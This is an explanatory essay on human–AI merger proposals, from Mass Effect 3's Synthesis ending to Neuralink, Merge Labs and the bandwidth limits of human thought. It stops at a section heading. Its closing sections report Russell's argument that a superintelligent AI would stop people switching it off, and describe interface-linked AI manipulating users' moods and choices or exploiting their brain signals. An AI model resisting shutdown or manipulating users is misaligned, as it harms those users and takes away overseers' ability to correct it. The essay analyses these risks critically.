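Javik, the last survivor of a civilisation that the Reapers destroyed 50,000 years earlier, tells of a race called the Zha, who used machines as symbiotes. The Reapers took over the machines, and Mass Effect Indoctrination quotes his memory of their swarms, which "blotted out the sky". This case bears most closely on Synthesis, because the Zha seem to have adopted the symbiotes for their own purposes. Both sides wanted the merger, but the Reapers could still turn it into a weapon by taking control of one side.

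Joining with machines is sometimes harmless or even helpful in the Mass Effect games. Shepard's synthetic parts and many soldiers' implants do no harm. Even Reaper code has a benign use, since it makes the geth individuals, and their peace with the quarians depends on letting them keep it. On the whole, joining with machines goes well when the people involved keep their own wills, and badly when others impose it for their own ends. By that standard, a merger that the Reapers' AI recommends should worry Shepard, even though the Extended Cut shows it turning out well.

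### What BioWare has said

BioWare at first encouraged people to interpret the endings without endorsing any one reading. Casey Hudson said in March 2012 that he had not wanted *Mass Effect 3* to be forgettable and was excited to see people debating what the endings meant. "There has always been a little bit of mystery there," he says in Game Informer's *BioWare Responds To Mass Effect 3 Criticism* (2012).

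The best evidence for the fans' reading comes from an app about the making of the game. *The Final Hours of Mass Effect 3 Sheds Light on Controversial Ending* (Harmon, 2012) reports that in November 2011 the developers were still considering a sequence in which the player would lose control of Shepard and discover that the Reapers had indoctrinated the hero. They dropped it because they could not get the mechanic to work alongside dialogue choices. Mac Walters, the lead writer, had also drafted a longer conversation in which players could question the Catalyst. He and Hudson cut it back, and Walters wanted the ending to produce "lots of speculation for everyone". Matt Rhodes, a concept artist, later published another abandoned idea, in which a villainous Shepard willingly accepts Reaper technology and becomes a second Saren.

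So the team did consider an indoctrinated Shepard. But developers often drop ideas, and a removed scene is poor evidence for what the remaining scenes mean. If anything, the scene suggests that they had intended to tell players openly about the indoctrination.

When asked about the indoctrination theory at a fan convention in April 2012, BioWare's Michael Gamble answered that "it illustrates how committed the fanbase is". *BioWare Brushes Off Mass Effect 3 "Indoctrination" Ending Theory* (Taylor, 2012) treats this as a rejection, though his answer sounds more like a polite way of not answering.

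Hepler was much clearer in a 2021 interview with TheGamer. He likes the theory but says fans created all of it. The ending is "a little trippy" because Shepard is close to death, and he allows that the child's words may have some subconscious power, but the team never held the meetings it would have needed to plant clues through the whole game. "We weren't that smart," he says. Hepler didn't decide the ending, so he may not have known every idea behind it. But he looked after the game's lore, so a plan that ran through the whole game would have been hard to hide from him. Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited* concludes that BioWare almost certainly did not intend the theory. According to Gizmodo, it has kept some supporters.

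### What the theory explains anyway

Much of the theory's appeal is that it treats the ending's faults as evidence. If the Catalyst is manipulating Shepard, it has a reason to argue badly and to leave the geth out of its history. A critic in Kotaku Australia complained that the ending seems worse the more a player understands the setting. Believers can reply that attentive players are the ones who notice the manipulation.

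The theory also gives players a way to win. *Is It Too Much to Ask That We're Allowed to Win* (2017), a study of posts on a BioWare forum, found that players were emotionally attached to their characters and expected to see the consequences of their choices, as in the earlier games. Indoctrination Theory offers a correct answer that a careful player can work out, and rewards it with Shepard's survival. It also means that choosing Destroy does not kill EDI or the geth, because the scene is a hallucination. This is suspiciously convenient, and one proponent admits the motive in Mass Effect Indoctrination, saying they would "much rather interpret the fiction in a way that makes it better".

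Under the full indoctrination theory, the consent objection no longer applies, because a Shepard who accepts Synthesis in a dream has changed nobody else. Anyone who thinks the ending wrongs billions of people therefore has to take it more literally than the theorists do.

A more modest version of this reading does not depend on a dream. The Catalyst commands the enemy, it has searched Shepard's memory for a face that will arouse sympathy, and Shepard cannot check anything it says. The site also distrusts the Catalyst because there are two accounts of its origin. The Catalyst's makers say they told it to preserve life, but it claims they wanted peace between organic beings and machines. Synthesis seems to follow naturally from the task as the Catalyst describes it, but not as its makers do.

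A Forbes writer whom the site quotes defends refusal by comparing the decision to finding a strange blue potion in a dungeon. Players drink it because potions in games usually help and they can always reload, but a real explorer would leave it alone. The site's own writer replies that refusing guarantees the deaths of the geth and EDI along with everyone else, so a Shepard who suspects a lie loses nothing by trying Destroy. That argument is sound if the only doubt is whether Destroy will work. It doesn't cover the possibility that the controls do something worse than the Catalyst says, though it is hard to imagine a worse outcome when the Reapers are already killing everyone.

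In Rock Paper Shotgun's *What's Right With Mass Effect 3's Ending*, the critic accepts the scene as real but blames the Catalyst's side for the choices. He thinks the Reapers sincerely believe they are doing good, but are wrong "from a position of enormous power" that dominates the player as well as the galaxy. Players get three bad options because a power that has lost its way is offering them, which he suggests may be the point. He chose Synthesis anyway, because three games had shown him what the geth could become. On his account, the merger can be offered sincerely and still be coercive, because the side offering it also chose the alternatives.

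## What do technologists mean when they propose merging with AI?

In the games, an AI offers the merger, but the real proposals come from people, some of whom have founded companies to carry them out. In Silicon Valley, "the merge" can mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

Technologists who want to merge with AI have different goals. Some want humans to keep pace with AI. Others want humans to keep control of it, which is a separate aim because a person could think as fast as a machine and still have no say in what it does. A few mainly want to enrich human experience, and would presumably want the technology even if AI posed no threat.

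### Kurzweil's larger mind

Ray Kurzweil gave the fullest account of merging with AI in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to link neurons with computers. The artificial part of each person's thinking would then grow until it far exceeded the biological part. He predicted the Singularity for 2045. In his account, machines do not overtake humanity as a rival species, because by then they are part of people.

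The unsigned You On AI Encyclopedia entry *The Merger of Biological and Non-Biological Intelligence* describes merging as an extension of the human being that preserves a person's values and experience. It adds that beyond a certain depth nobody could realistically go back, because people would need the added abilities to function.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his date of 2045. He still expects AI to reach human level by 2029, and expects people to connect their brains to remote computers during the 2030s. His aim has hardly changed in two decades. He wants people to become more intelligent and creative and to live much longer, and keeping pace with AI follows from that.

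In 2026 Kurzweil joined Subsense, a start-up whose plans resemble his old prediction. Fortune (2026) describes a nasal spray that would carry charged nanoparticles into the brain. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The particles are much simpler than the robots Kurzweil predicted, since the cap controls them. Subsense has raised $27 million, but the cap it showed to reporters was a non-working mock-up, and according to Fortune the technology is years away if it ever leaves the laboratory.

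### Musk and the fear of being left behind

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. That June he told a technology conference that even if a superintelligent AI were benign, people would be so far beneath it that they would be like house cats. At Neuralink's first public presentation, in July 2019, he described the long-term goal as symbiosis with AI and said that a fast enough connection would give people the option of keeping up with it.

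Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries each second. He considers people partly cyborgs already, because they own phones and computers that store and calculate far more than they can. But people take in information quickly through their eyes and send it out slowly through their thumbs. An implant would speed up the output.

This is an argument for keeping pace with AI, but it would need a further step to show that people would have control. A person with a very fast connection to an AI could still follow its advice on everything.

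*The Merge*, Vance's magazine portrait of Neuralink's first patient, presents Musk as still expecting humans and machines to become one. He gives symbiosis as his reason for having the company, but its current product treats paralysis. When he announced the product in October 2026, he hoped that within a few years implants would carry signals past damaged nerves and "enable people to use their hands and walk again", according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.

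### Altman's one team

OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman made "the merge" a common phrase with his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the date of the merge between 2025 and 2075, but he thought it had already begun, so gradually that people were failing to notice.

Altman's evidence is bleak. He writes that "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," that social media determines how people feel, and that search engines determine what they think. In a footnote he says he is angrier and less able to concentrate than he used to be. If this is the early merge, it consists largely of people losing control to software, so he can hardly be recommending it as a way to keep control.

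He recommends merging because he thinks the alternative is worse. He expects AI to surpass humans unless humanity destroys itself first, and he argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, he guesses, humans will start up digital intelligence and then fade away, like a small program that exists only to load a larger one.

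The argument assumes that an AI would want to dominate. It also doesn't explain why being joined would make the members of the team care about one another. Electrodes might let a person and an AI exchange information very quickly without making their goals any less opposed. Of the three aims, Altman's proposal is closest to keeping pace, though his real goal is to avoid a war that humans would lose. He mostly takes for granted that merging would make such a war less likely.

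His tone has since become calmer. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by TechRadar, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them." A critic in The Nation (2026) contrasts that sentence with the 2017 essay, and suspects that Altman, after years of expecting humanity not to last in its present form, is trying to soothe a public worried about layoffs.

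The two statements are technically compatible, because a person who had merged with an AI would be augmented. But tools remain separate from the people who use them, and in 2017 Altman doubted that humans could stay separate and survive. Either he has become more confident that people can live alongside AI, or he is describing the same expectation in more comfortable terms, and a single social media post is not enough to tell which.

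### Buterin's case for staying in charge

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the clearest advocate of merging as a means of control. He made his case in "My techno-optimism", a November 2023 essay replying to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted more caution about AI (Fortune, 2023).

Buterin argues that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government becomes powerful enough to find and stop every small group working on its own computers, and he does not want such a government. But a superintelligence might think a thousand times faster than people do, and no group of humans operating tools by hand could keep up with it. He concludes that people who want to cooperate with machines on reasonable terms must join with them much more closely.

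Buterin's first step is brain–computer interfaces. FXStreet (2023) reports his estimate that they would cut the time a person and a machine take to respond to each other from seconds to milliseconds, letting humans keep "meaningful agency" over the world. Musk worries that slow humans will become irrelevant, while Buterin worries that they will approve decisions too late to affect them.

The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap* reaches a similar conclusion. Its writer thinks that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and suspects that humanity will accept the risks of going without them. The writer also doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world unless humans and machines merge faster.

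Both arguments depend on the claim that there is no option between a surveillance state and a merger. Governments might, for example, control the few factories that make the most advanced chips without controlling people's laptops. Buterin could answer that this would only delay the problem, since computers keep improving. That seems right, but a delay would also help his own plan, because the interfaces he has in mind do not exist yet. He returned to the question in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The host's list of topics includes whether humans can merge with AI.

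### Merge Labs

Altman's own attempt at the technology, Merge Labs, was publicly announced on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) says that he sits on its board. OpenAI, where he is chief executive, thus invested in a company he had helped to found. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes his role as being "in a personal capacity".

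OpenAI gives a modest reason for investing. It argues that computers become more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly, and that a brain–computer interface would be a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". This makes the interface sound like the successor to the touchscreen, with no mention of humans and AI as rival species.

Alex Blania, another co-founder, states the third aim, enriching experience. He told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that if very capable AI is coming, people need a way to use it to become more imaginative and understand more. He considers such a device as important as the AI itself because it "widens our own experience of the world and the universe". The official mission, to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", is broad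 enough to cover all three aims and so commits the company to very little.

Existing brain implants place electrodes next to neurons, which gives a clear signal from a small area. Deeper electrodes risk more tissue damage, and scars can blur the signal over time. Merge Labs plans to combine two technologies to read much more of the brain without putting anything solid into it.

One is ultrasound, which doctors use to see unborn babies. It travels many centimetres into tissue, while the electrodes of the most ambitious current implants reach a few millimetres. Sumner Norman, a co-founder who had built ultrasound interfaces at the non-profit Forest Neurotech, told Core Memory that it can show large parts of the brain, perhaps all of it, at a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre. That is detailed for a picture of the whole brain but coarse for reading neurons, since a cube that wide holds dozens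 of them. Ultrasound by itself also mostly detects changes in blood flow, which come a second or so after the neurons fire.

The other technology is meant to close this gap. Neuroscientists have long altered the neurons of laboratory animals to produce proteins that glow when the cells are active, but light does not travel far through the brain. Mikhail Shapiro, a co-founder and Caltech professor, has developed similar proteins that respond to sound, which Norman calls "molecular reporters". Ultrasound would show the activity of neurons carrying these proteins. It might also change neurons' activity, which would let the device send information into the brain as well as read from it.

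The company has not said how the proteins would get into a person's neurons. Core Memory assumes that it would use gene therapy, which delivers genetic instructions so that the cells make the protein themselves. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first ultrasound device might have to sit inside the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain, so it could still require surgery. A wearable version might come only later.

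The founders acknowledge this. "There's still a lot of scientific risk," says Blania, who expects the work to take many years. The launch announcement, quoted in Observer, describes a horizon of "decades rather than years". Core Memory's account is friendly, and its writer introduced Altman to Norman in 2024, so its list of obstacles is probably not exaggerated.

Other investors are also funding ultrasound devices that read the brain without surgery. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to build on this approach, using chips from Butterfly Network. Avoiding surgery matters because healthy people will rarely agree to have their skulls opened. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, Altman has said he would not implant anything in his head, but he would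 like to be able to think a question and have ChatGPT answer.

### What implants do now

The devices that work today read electrical signals from the brains of paralysed people. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move a hand. Software learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements and moves a cursor accordingly. According to the company, after a few minutes people stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

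Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024, eight years after an accident paralysed him from the neck down. Until then, Vance writes, he had tapped a screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant let him browse the web and play chess, but some of its threads in his brain later pulled back. After Neuralink changed its procedure, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), a French summary of the company's own publications.

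Neuralink counted 21 trial participants at the end of January 2026, and Tesla Mag still gave that as the latest official number on 30 October. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* independently confirms seven of them, who all had surgery in London between October and December 2025. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, an undated blog post by a vendor, reports a 26th, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The trials run in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, and no health authority has approved the device for sale.

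The company's headline measure is bits per second. Researchers usually obtain it by asking someone to click on targets in a grid, and a common formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) ÷ t

where N is the number of possible targets, C the number of correct selections, W the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. On a grid of 1,000 squares, each correct click is worth about 10 bits. A person who makes a little more than one correct click per second, with no mistakes, therefore scores about 11.

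On 2 October 2026 Neuralink announced 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. In the announcement, which ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces, the company says this is better than most able-bodied people manage. By its figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently verified the comparison, and Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, warns that such numbers are hard to compare between systems.

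Another result in the same announcement may matter more to patients. The signals that an implant records drift over time, so users have had to retrain the software almost every day. Neuralink trained a general model of neural activity on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, and says that calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some users. Łysoń considers this everyday reliability the more interesting question, and that seems right, because a paralysed person will probably notice an extra hour a week more than an extra bit per second.

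Typing and speech are easier to judge, since most people know what 40 words a minute is like, but their rates in bits depend on how predictable the language is assumed to be. At five characters a word, 40 words a minute is 3.3 characters a second. If every letter and space were equally likely, that would be about 16 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a letter carries only about one bit on average, which puts the same typing at about 3 bits per second.

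| Device or team | People | Task | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 21 by January 2026 | Moving a cursor | 11.32 bits per second |
| Neuralink | Some of the same participants | Typing with imagined finger movements | 40 words a minute |
| BrainGate | 2 | Typing at home with attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute, 1.6% of words wrong |
| University of California, Davis | 1 | Speaking at home | 99% accuracy over two years |
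| Paradromics | 1 in its long-term trial | Speech and computer control | Trial under way |

Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), which reports the slower typing result, gives better information about errors. One participant had advanced ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, and the other had a spinal cord injury. Setting up the system took as few as 30 sentences. Part of the accuracy comes from a language model that corrects the decoded letters, so the text is partly the software's prediction of what the person meant.

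The most impressive evidence for long-term use comes from Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose electrodes turn his attempts to speak into words. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* explains that earlier systems had shown promise in the laboratory and that the Davis team set out to test one at home. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 15 June 2026. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harrell used the device for two years without researchers present and works full time. Harrell is one person, and others may do less well, but for him the implant is a successful medical device.

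Neuralink has its own speech trial, VOICE, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives its target as 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation. Paradromics, an American rival, is at an earlier stage. After the American regulator allowed its trial in November 2025, surgeons at the University of Michigan implanted its device in a woman whose motor neuron disease makes speech difficult. Paradromics will follow her for six years. University of Michigan Health also reports that a surgical team temporarily implanted the device in an epilepsy patient in June 2025 to check that it was safe and could record signals.

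Paradromics also advertises more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. That rate is about 18 times Neuralink's record, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Paradromics' figure comes from a benchmark of how much information the hardware can collect, while Neuralink's comes from a person clicking on targets. Paradromics does make a fair point that its competitors' recorded demonstrations can hide long delays, which would ruin a conversation.

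### From patients to everyone else

Norman argues that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", because the technology that gives back a lost function will eventually create new ones. The engineering may well carry over, but healthy users wouldn't get the same benefit. The implant transformed Arbaugh's life because his alternative was a mouth stick. A healthy person can use a mouse, which performs about as well as Neuralink's implant and needs no surgery, so an implant would have to perform far better to give them any benefit.

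The plans for healthy people are therefore still promises. UNIAN reports that Neuralink intends to start giving healthy people implants by 2030 so that they can control computers and talk to chatbots by thought. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports that in January 2026 Musk announced a more capable version of Telepathy, along with Blindsight, an implant for restoring vision. UNIAN also says that the American regulator has approved Blindsight, but it seems to have misunderstood the "breakthrough device" designation that Basenor mentions, which speeds up a device's review but does not permit its sale.

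Blindsight also matters to the idea of merging because it is meant to write to the brain. Telepathy and the speech implants only read from the brain, so the computer's output still reaches the person through their eyes and ears. The technologists' proposals require both reading and writing. For an answer to appear in the mind, as Altman would like, a device must write to the brain, and writing a thought is presumably much harder than producing the spots of light that a vision implant aims for.

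These trials came closest to merging a person with AI in a patient's home in October 2026. Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours with a participant in the speech trial and built eight new features for him, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. He can now imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, carries it out on his computer. Neuralink presents this as a first example of what a faster link between brain and machine would make possible.

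For now it is a voice assistant for someone who cannot use his voice. The AI remains a separate program that acts on his instructions as it would if anyone else typed them. Tesla Mag reports that the company emphasizes a different feature, which lets him use the voice from his implant in ordinary phone calls. He and his wife began their relationship on the phone, and he can now call her again.

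## Would a brain–computer interface protect people from dangerous AI?

The participant in Neuralink's speech trial benefits from his implant whether or not AI ever becomes dangerous. Musk, Altman and Buterin hope that a much closer link will also protect healthy people from machines more capable than they are. Their reasons differ, but the core of the argument has four steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than unaided people.
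2. The danger to people comes from this gap.
3. A fast link between brain and computer would close the gap.
4. People with such a link would therefore be safer.

Someone could agree with everything here about AI and still doubt the third step, which is a claim about the brain.

### Does the danger come from the gap?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, responds to sceptics who argue that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, he replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet survive only because people allow it. By the same logic, an AI would not have to beat humans at everything to have them at its mercy.

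He explains the danger differently from Musk, though. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so a powerful machine may damage whatever the objective leaves out. In one of his examples, which has already happened, social-media algorithms that were supposed to get clicks learned to manipulate users' preferences. He also expects a superintelligent machine to prevent people from switching it off, even if it has no will to live, because it cannot reach its objective while it is off.

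On this account, the danger depends on the machine's objective as well as the gap. A machine with a bad objective is most dangerous when people cannot correct it, but a very capable machine with a good objective would presumably threaten nobody. Russell wants researchers to replace the standard model, and doing so would deal with the objective. He doesn't discuss implants in the article, but his argument applies to them. A link to the brain leaves the machine's objective unchanged, so at most it can help people notice that something has gone wrong and stop the machine.

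Brain–computer interfaces could be worth having if nobody manages to give AI safe goals. A reader argues this in the comments on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams on the forum LessWrong that summarise the philosopher's 2014 book. The reader would prefer an AI with safe goals, but calls the interfaces "a sensible backup plan" in case work on those goals goes slowly.

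### How fast do people think?

Musk bases the third step on bandwidth. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." He assumes the mind has much more to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, call this belief "the Musk illusion". They estimate that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

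To get this figure, they ask how many different outcomes a person can choose among in a given time. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At the usual one bit per character for English, that gives:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, since they leave the text the same.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that the typist isn't held back by slow fingers. A competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so this person took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second while the hands did very little. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying as solving, and solving should take much longer if the hands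 were the bottleneck.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing quickly between signals | about 5 |
| Expert typing in English | 10 |
| Professional play in the video game *StarCraft* | 10 |
| Studying a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Following spoken English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
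| Speaking, measured in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister collected these figures, and "about 10" describes them loosely. Part of the spread probably comes from different ways of accounting for how predictable language is, since listeners can hardly be missing two-thirds of what speakers say. A range of 5 to 50 would be safer, and using it makes little difference to the argument.

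The senses take in far more information than people act on. Each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, roughly a hundred million times as much as a person acts on. What the eye takes in is not yet thought, and the brain filters out nearly all of it, so the gap doesn't imply a huge stock of thoughts waiting for a way out. Zheng and Meister think people overestimate their inner lives because they could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to do them all at once.

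Paradromics, which makes implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that a pianist plays the notes, listens to the sound, keeps their posture and works the pedals all at once, which it thinks must far exceed 10 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a possible reply. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, and the body handles the grip, the muscles and the small corrections without further choices. The same is true of most of what a pianist's body does.

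Paradromics still has a point about music. Zheng and Meister's rule counts the force of a keystroke whenever it matters to the task, and it matters to a pianist's audience. Counting it would raise the figure, but hardly to thousands of bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay on the company's site, Matt Angle accepts that people stay below 50 bits per second across many kinds of task.

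### What would a link a hundred times faster add?

Suppose someone wants to give an AI a 20-word instruction, which is about 100 characters and so about 100 bits. Thinking at 10 bits per second, they need 10 seconds to work out what to say. If they type it as they think of it, and type well, the instruction also takes 10 seconds to send. The rate at which it reaches the AI is the smaller of two numbers:

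rate = min(speed of thought, speed of link)

A person who has only 10 bits per second to send will send at that rate whether the link can carry 10 bits per second or 1,000.

The link helps a little more if the person finishes thinking before starting to type. The job then takes 10 seconds of thought plus 10 seconds of typing, and the faster link cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10.1. A link a million times faster would save only another tenth of a second.

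If people think at 50 bits per second, the top of the published range, a brain–computer interface would let them communicate five times as fast as typing. Zheng and Meister recommend that Musk use a telephone instead. Speaking aloud, at 39 bits per second, gives people most of that speed gain without surgery, and AI that understands speech is easy to find.

The same calculation shows why implants are so useful to patients. Zheng and Meister calculate that an implant that decodes imagined handwriting produced 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Raising that to 10 bits per second would make its user nearly seven times faster, because the link is the bottleneck for that person. For cursor control, the best laboratory results with ordinary hands are 10 to 12 bits per second, and Neuralink's latest record is already within that range.

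Jiang accepts the 10-bit estimate but points out that it comes entirely from people using their bodies. A faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist, though nobody has measured one, and he doubts it could be many times faster. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their main rhythms have kept nearly the same timing. He draws on the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who suggests that the speed of muscles may have set the speed of the brain that controls them.

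Buterin's version of the argument depends more on delay than on bandwidth, but a faster link does not remove the time it takes to choose. In laboratory experiments, people choose between signals at about 5 bits per second, so picking one of eight options, which is 3 bits, takes about 0.6 seconds. An implant could save the part of that time spent pressing a button. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, as Buterin imagines, those 0.6 seconds give it the equivalent of ten minutes to think.

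A designer could get around the delay by having the computer act on brain activity before the person has finished deciding. Jiang notes that decoders can already anticipate words this way, with real gains in speed. However, the brain also prepares words that a person never says and movements they cancel. Jiang therefore distinguishes what a machine can decode from what a person has chosen, confirmed and taken responsibility for. Confirming takes time, so past a certain speed the link can get faster only by leaving the person out of some decisions. This would be a bad trade for people who want to stay in charge of AI.

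### Could an add-on think in parallel?

The reader who wanted a backup plan replies that the extra thinking could happen outside the brain, in an exocortex, an artificial addition that does some of the brain's work. Engineers might copy some parts of the brain before others. Until they can copy the rest, the reader argues, a hybrid of person and machine would do better than either alone, just as a competent chess player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers.

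The chess example was fair when the book came out, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. That suggests a hybrid's advantage may be temporary. The reader more or less agrees and expects the machine parts to take over more and more of the thinking "until the organic brains were only a tiny fraction of the mind".

An exocortex could present its conclusions to the person, who would then consider them one at a time at the usual speed. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although comparing many at once would be a great advantage. The exocortex could instead act on its conclusions without waiting for the person. It would then be as fast as any other computer, but it would also be a separate decision-maker with aims of its own, and connecting it to a person's brain would not make those aims good.

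A more modest add-on avoids this choice. Ten bits are enough to pick one option from about a thousand, so a good assistant could let people do more with the same slow minds by offering them better options. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that paralysed people could direct a helpful robot with a few spoken words. But an assistant like this works just as well through a screen or a loudspeaker, and it gives a great deal of power to whatever chooses the options.

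Bostrom had reached much the same conclusion in *Superintelligence*, which another commenter on the LessWrong diagrams quotes at length. He thought it unlikely that many people would soon use brain implants to enhance themselves. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. In one study, people with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Healthy people would want a very large benefit before accepting such risks, and they can get most of the benefits of a computer, including internet access, through their eyes and hands.

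His deeper objection was that sending the brain more data would do little to make a person think faster unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that interprets it. The retina can already send nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. Since the machinery to be upgraded includes almost the whole brain, the result would be a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom considered another name for human-level AI, and which would not need to be inside a skull. According to *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, he thought brains are "probably bottlenecked in other ways anyway", and Zheng and Meister's estimate, published ten years later, puts some numbers on that guess.

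One of Bostrom's objections has weakened over time. Commenters replied that surgery would become safer, that methods working through the skull were showing promise, and that treatments would gradually become enhancements and so find buyers. Merge Labs and others want to build ultrasound devices that work through the skull, though none yet does what an electrode does. One commenter also objected that the eyes solve only half the problem, because the body sends information out much more slowly than it takes it in. Musk makes the same argument, and the reply to both is that the mind has little more to send.

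### What if the AI has the wrong goals?

The case considered so far is an AI that is on the person's side but too fast for them. If the AI's goals are wrong, the interface may make matters worse, because it gives the AI a channel into the person it might harm.

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes how a brain–computer interface could manipulate its user without any malice. Engineers connect a large AI model to the interface and train it to improve some measure, such as speed or the time people spend using it. Small nudges to a user's mood or choices improve the model's score, so training reinforces them. The user does not notice, because much brain activity is unconscious and people readily invent reasons for choices they did not really make. Interfaces that both read and stimulate the brain create a feedback loop, which could change the brain's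 circuits over time.

A brain–computer interface could make the manipulation in Russell's social-media example more effective. The recommendation algorithms he describes learned to shift people's preferences using only a screen, with clicks as feedback. An AI that could read a user's brain would learn much sooner which nudges worked.

A device that only reads brain signals is less dangerous than one that also stimulates the brain, but it still carries risks. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth interface to a side-channel probe, a tool that extracts information from a system by a route its designers did not intend. He expects such interfaces to detect attention, fatigue, emotion and half-formed intentions with increasing precision. A hostile AI could use this information to decide what to show the user on screen. The safety argument, however, calls for a two-way link too fast for people to examine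 each signal, and an attacker would want the same features that are supposed to protect them.

People could also attack an interface. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that an interface could malfunction, or that someone could hijack it and harm the user or other people. They recommend security standards and making manufacturers liable. They also raise a harder case, in which the recording shows that a harmful command came from the user's own brain, but as an automatic thought over which the user had little control. A very fast interface might act on such thoughts before the user could stop it.

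Brain activity is a poor record of what people want on reflection, which limits how much the link could also help with an AI's goals. Russell objects to the standard model because people cannot state their objectives completely, and perhaps a machine could read the parts they leave out. But brain activity also includes the reply someone thought of and decided not to send, so the machine would need to know which impulses the person rejects. Present devices are a long way from that. Erler and Müller report that even a headset that measures a student's attention reliably may not be able to tell whether the student is attending to the lesson or to a phone.

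The fourth step has another weakness. Even if the link worked perfectly, it would protect only the people who had it, and it would give them abilities that others lacked.

### Augmentation as a defence

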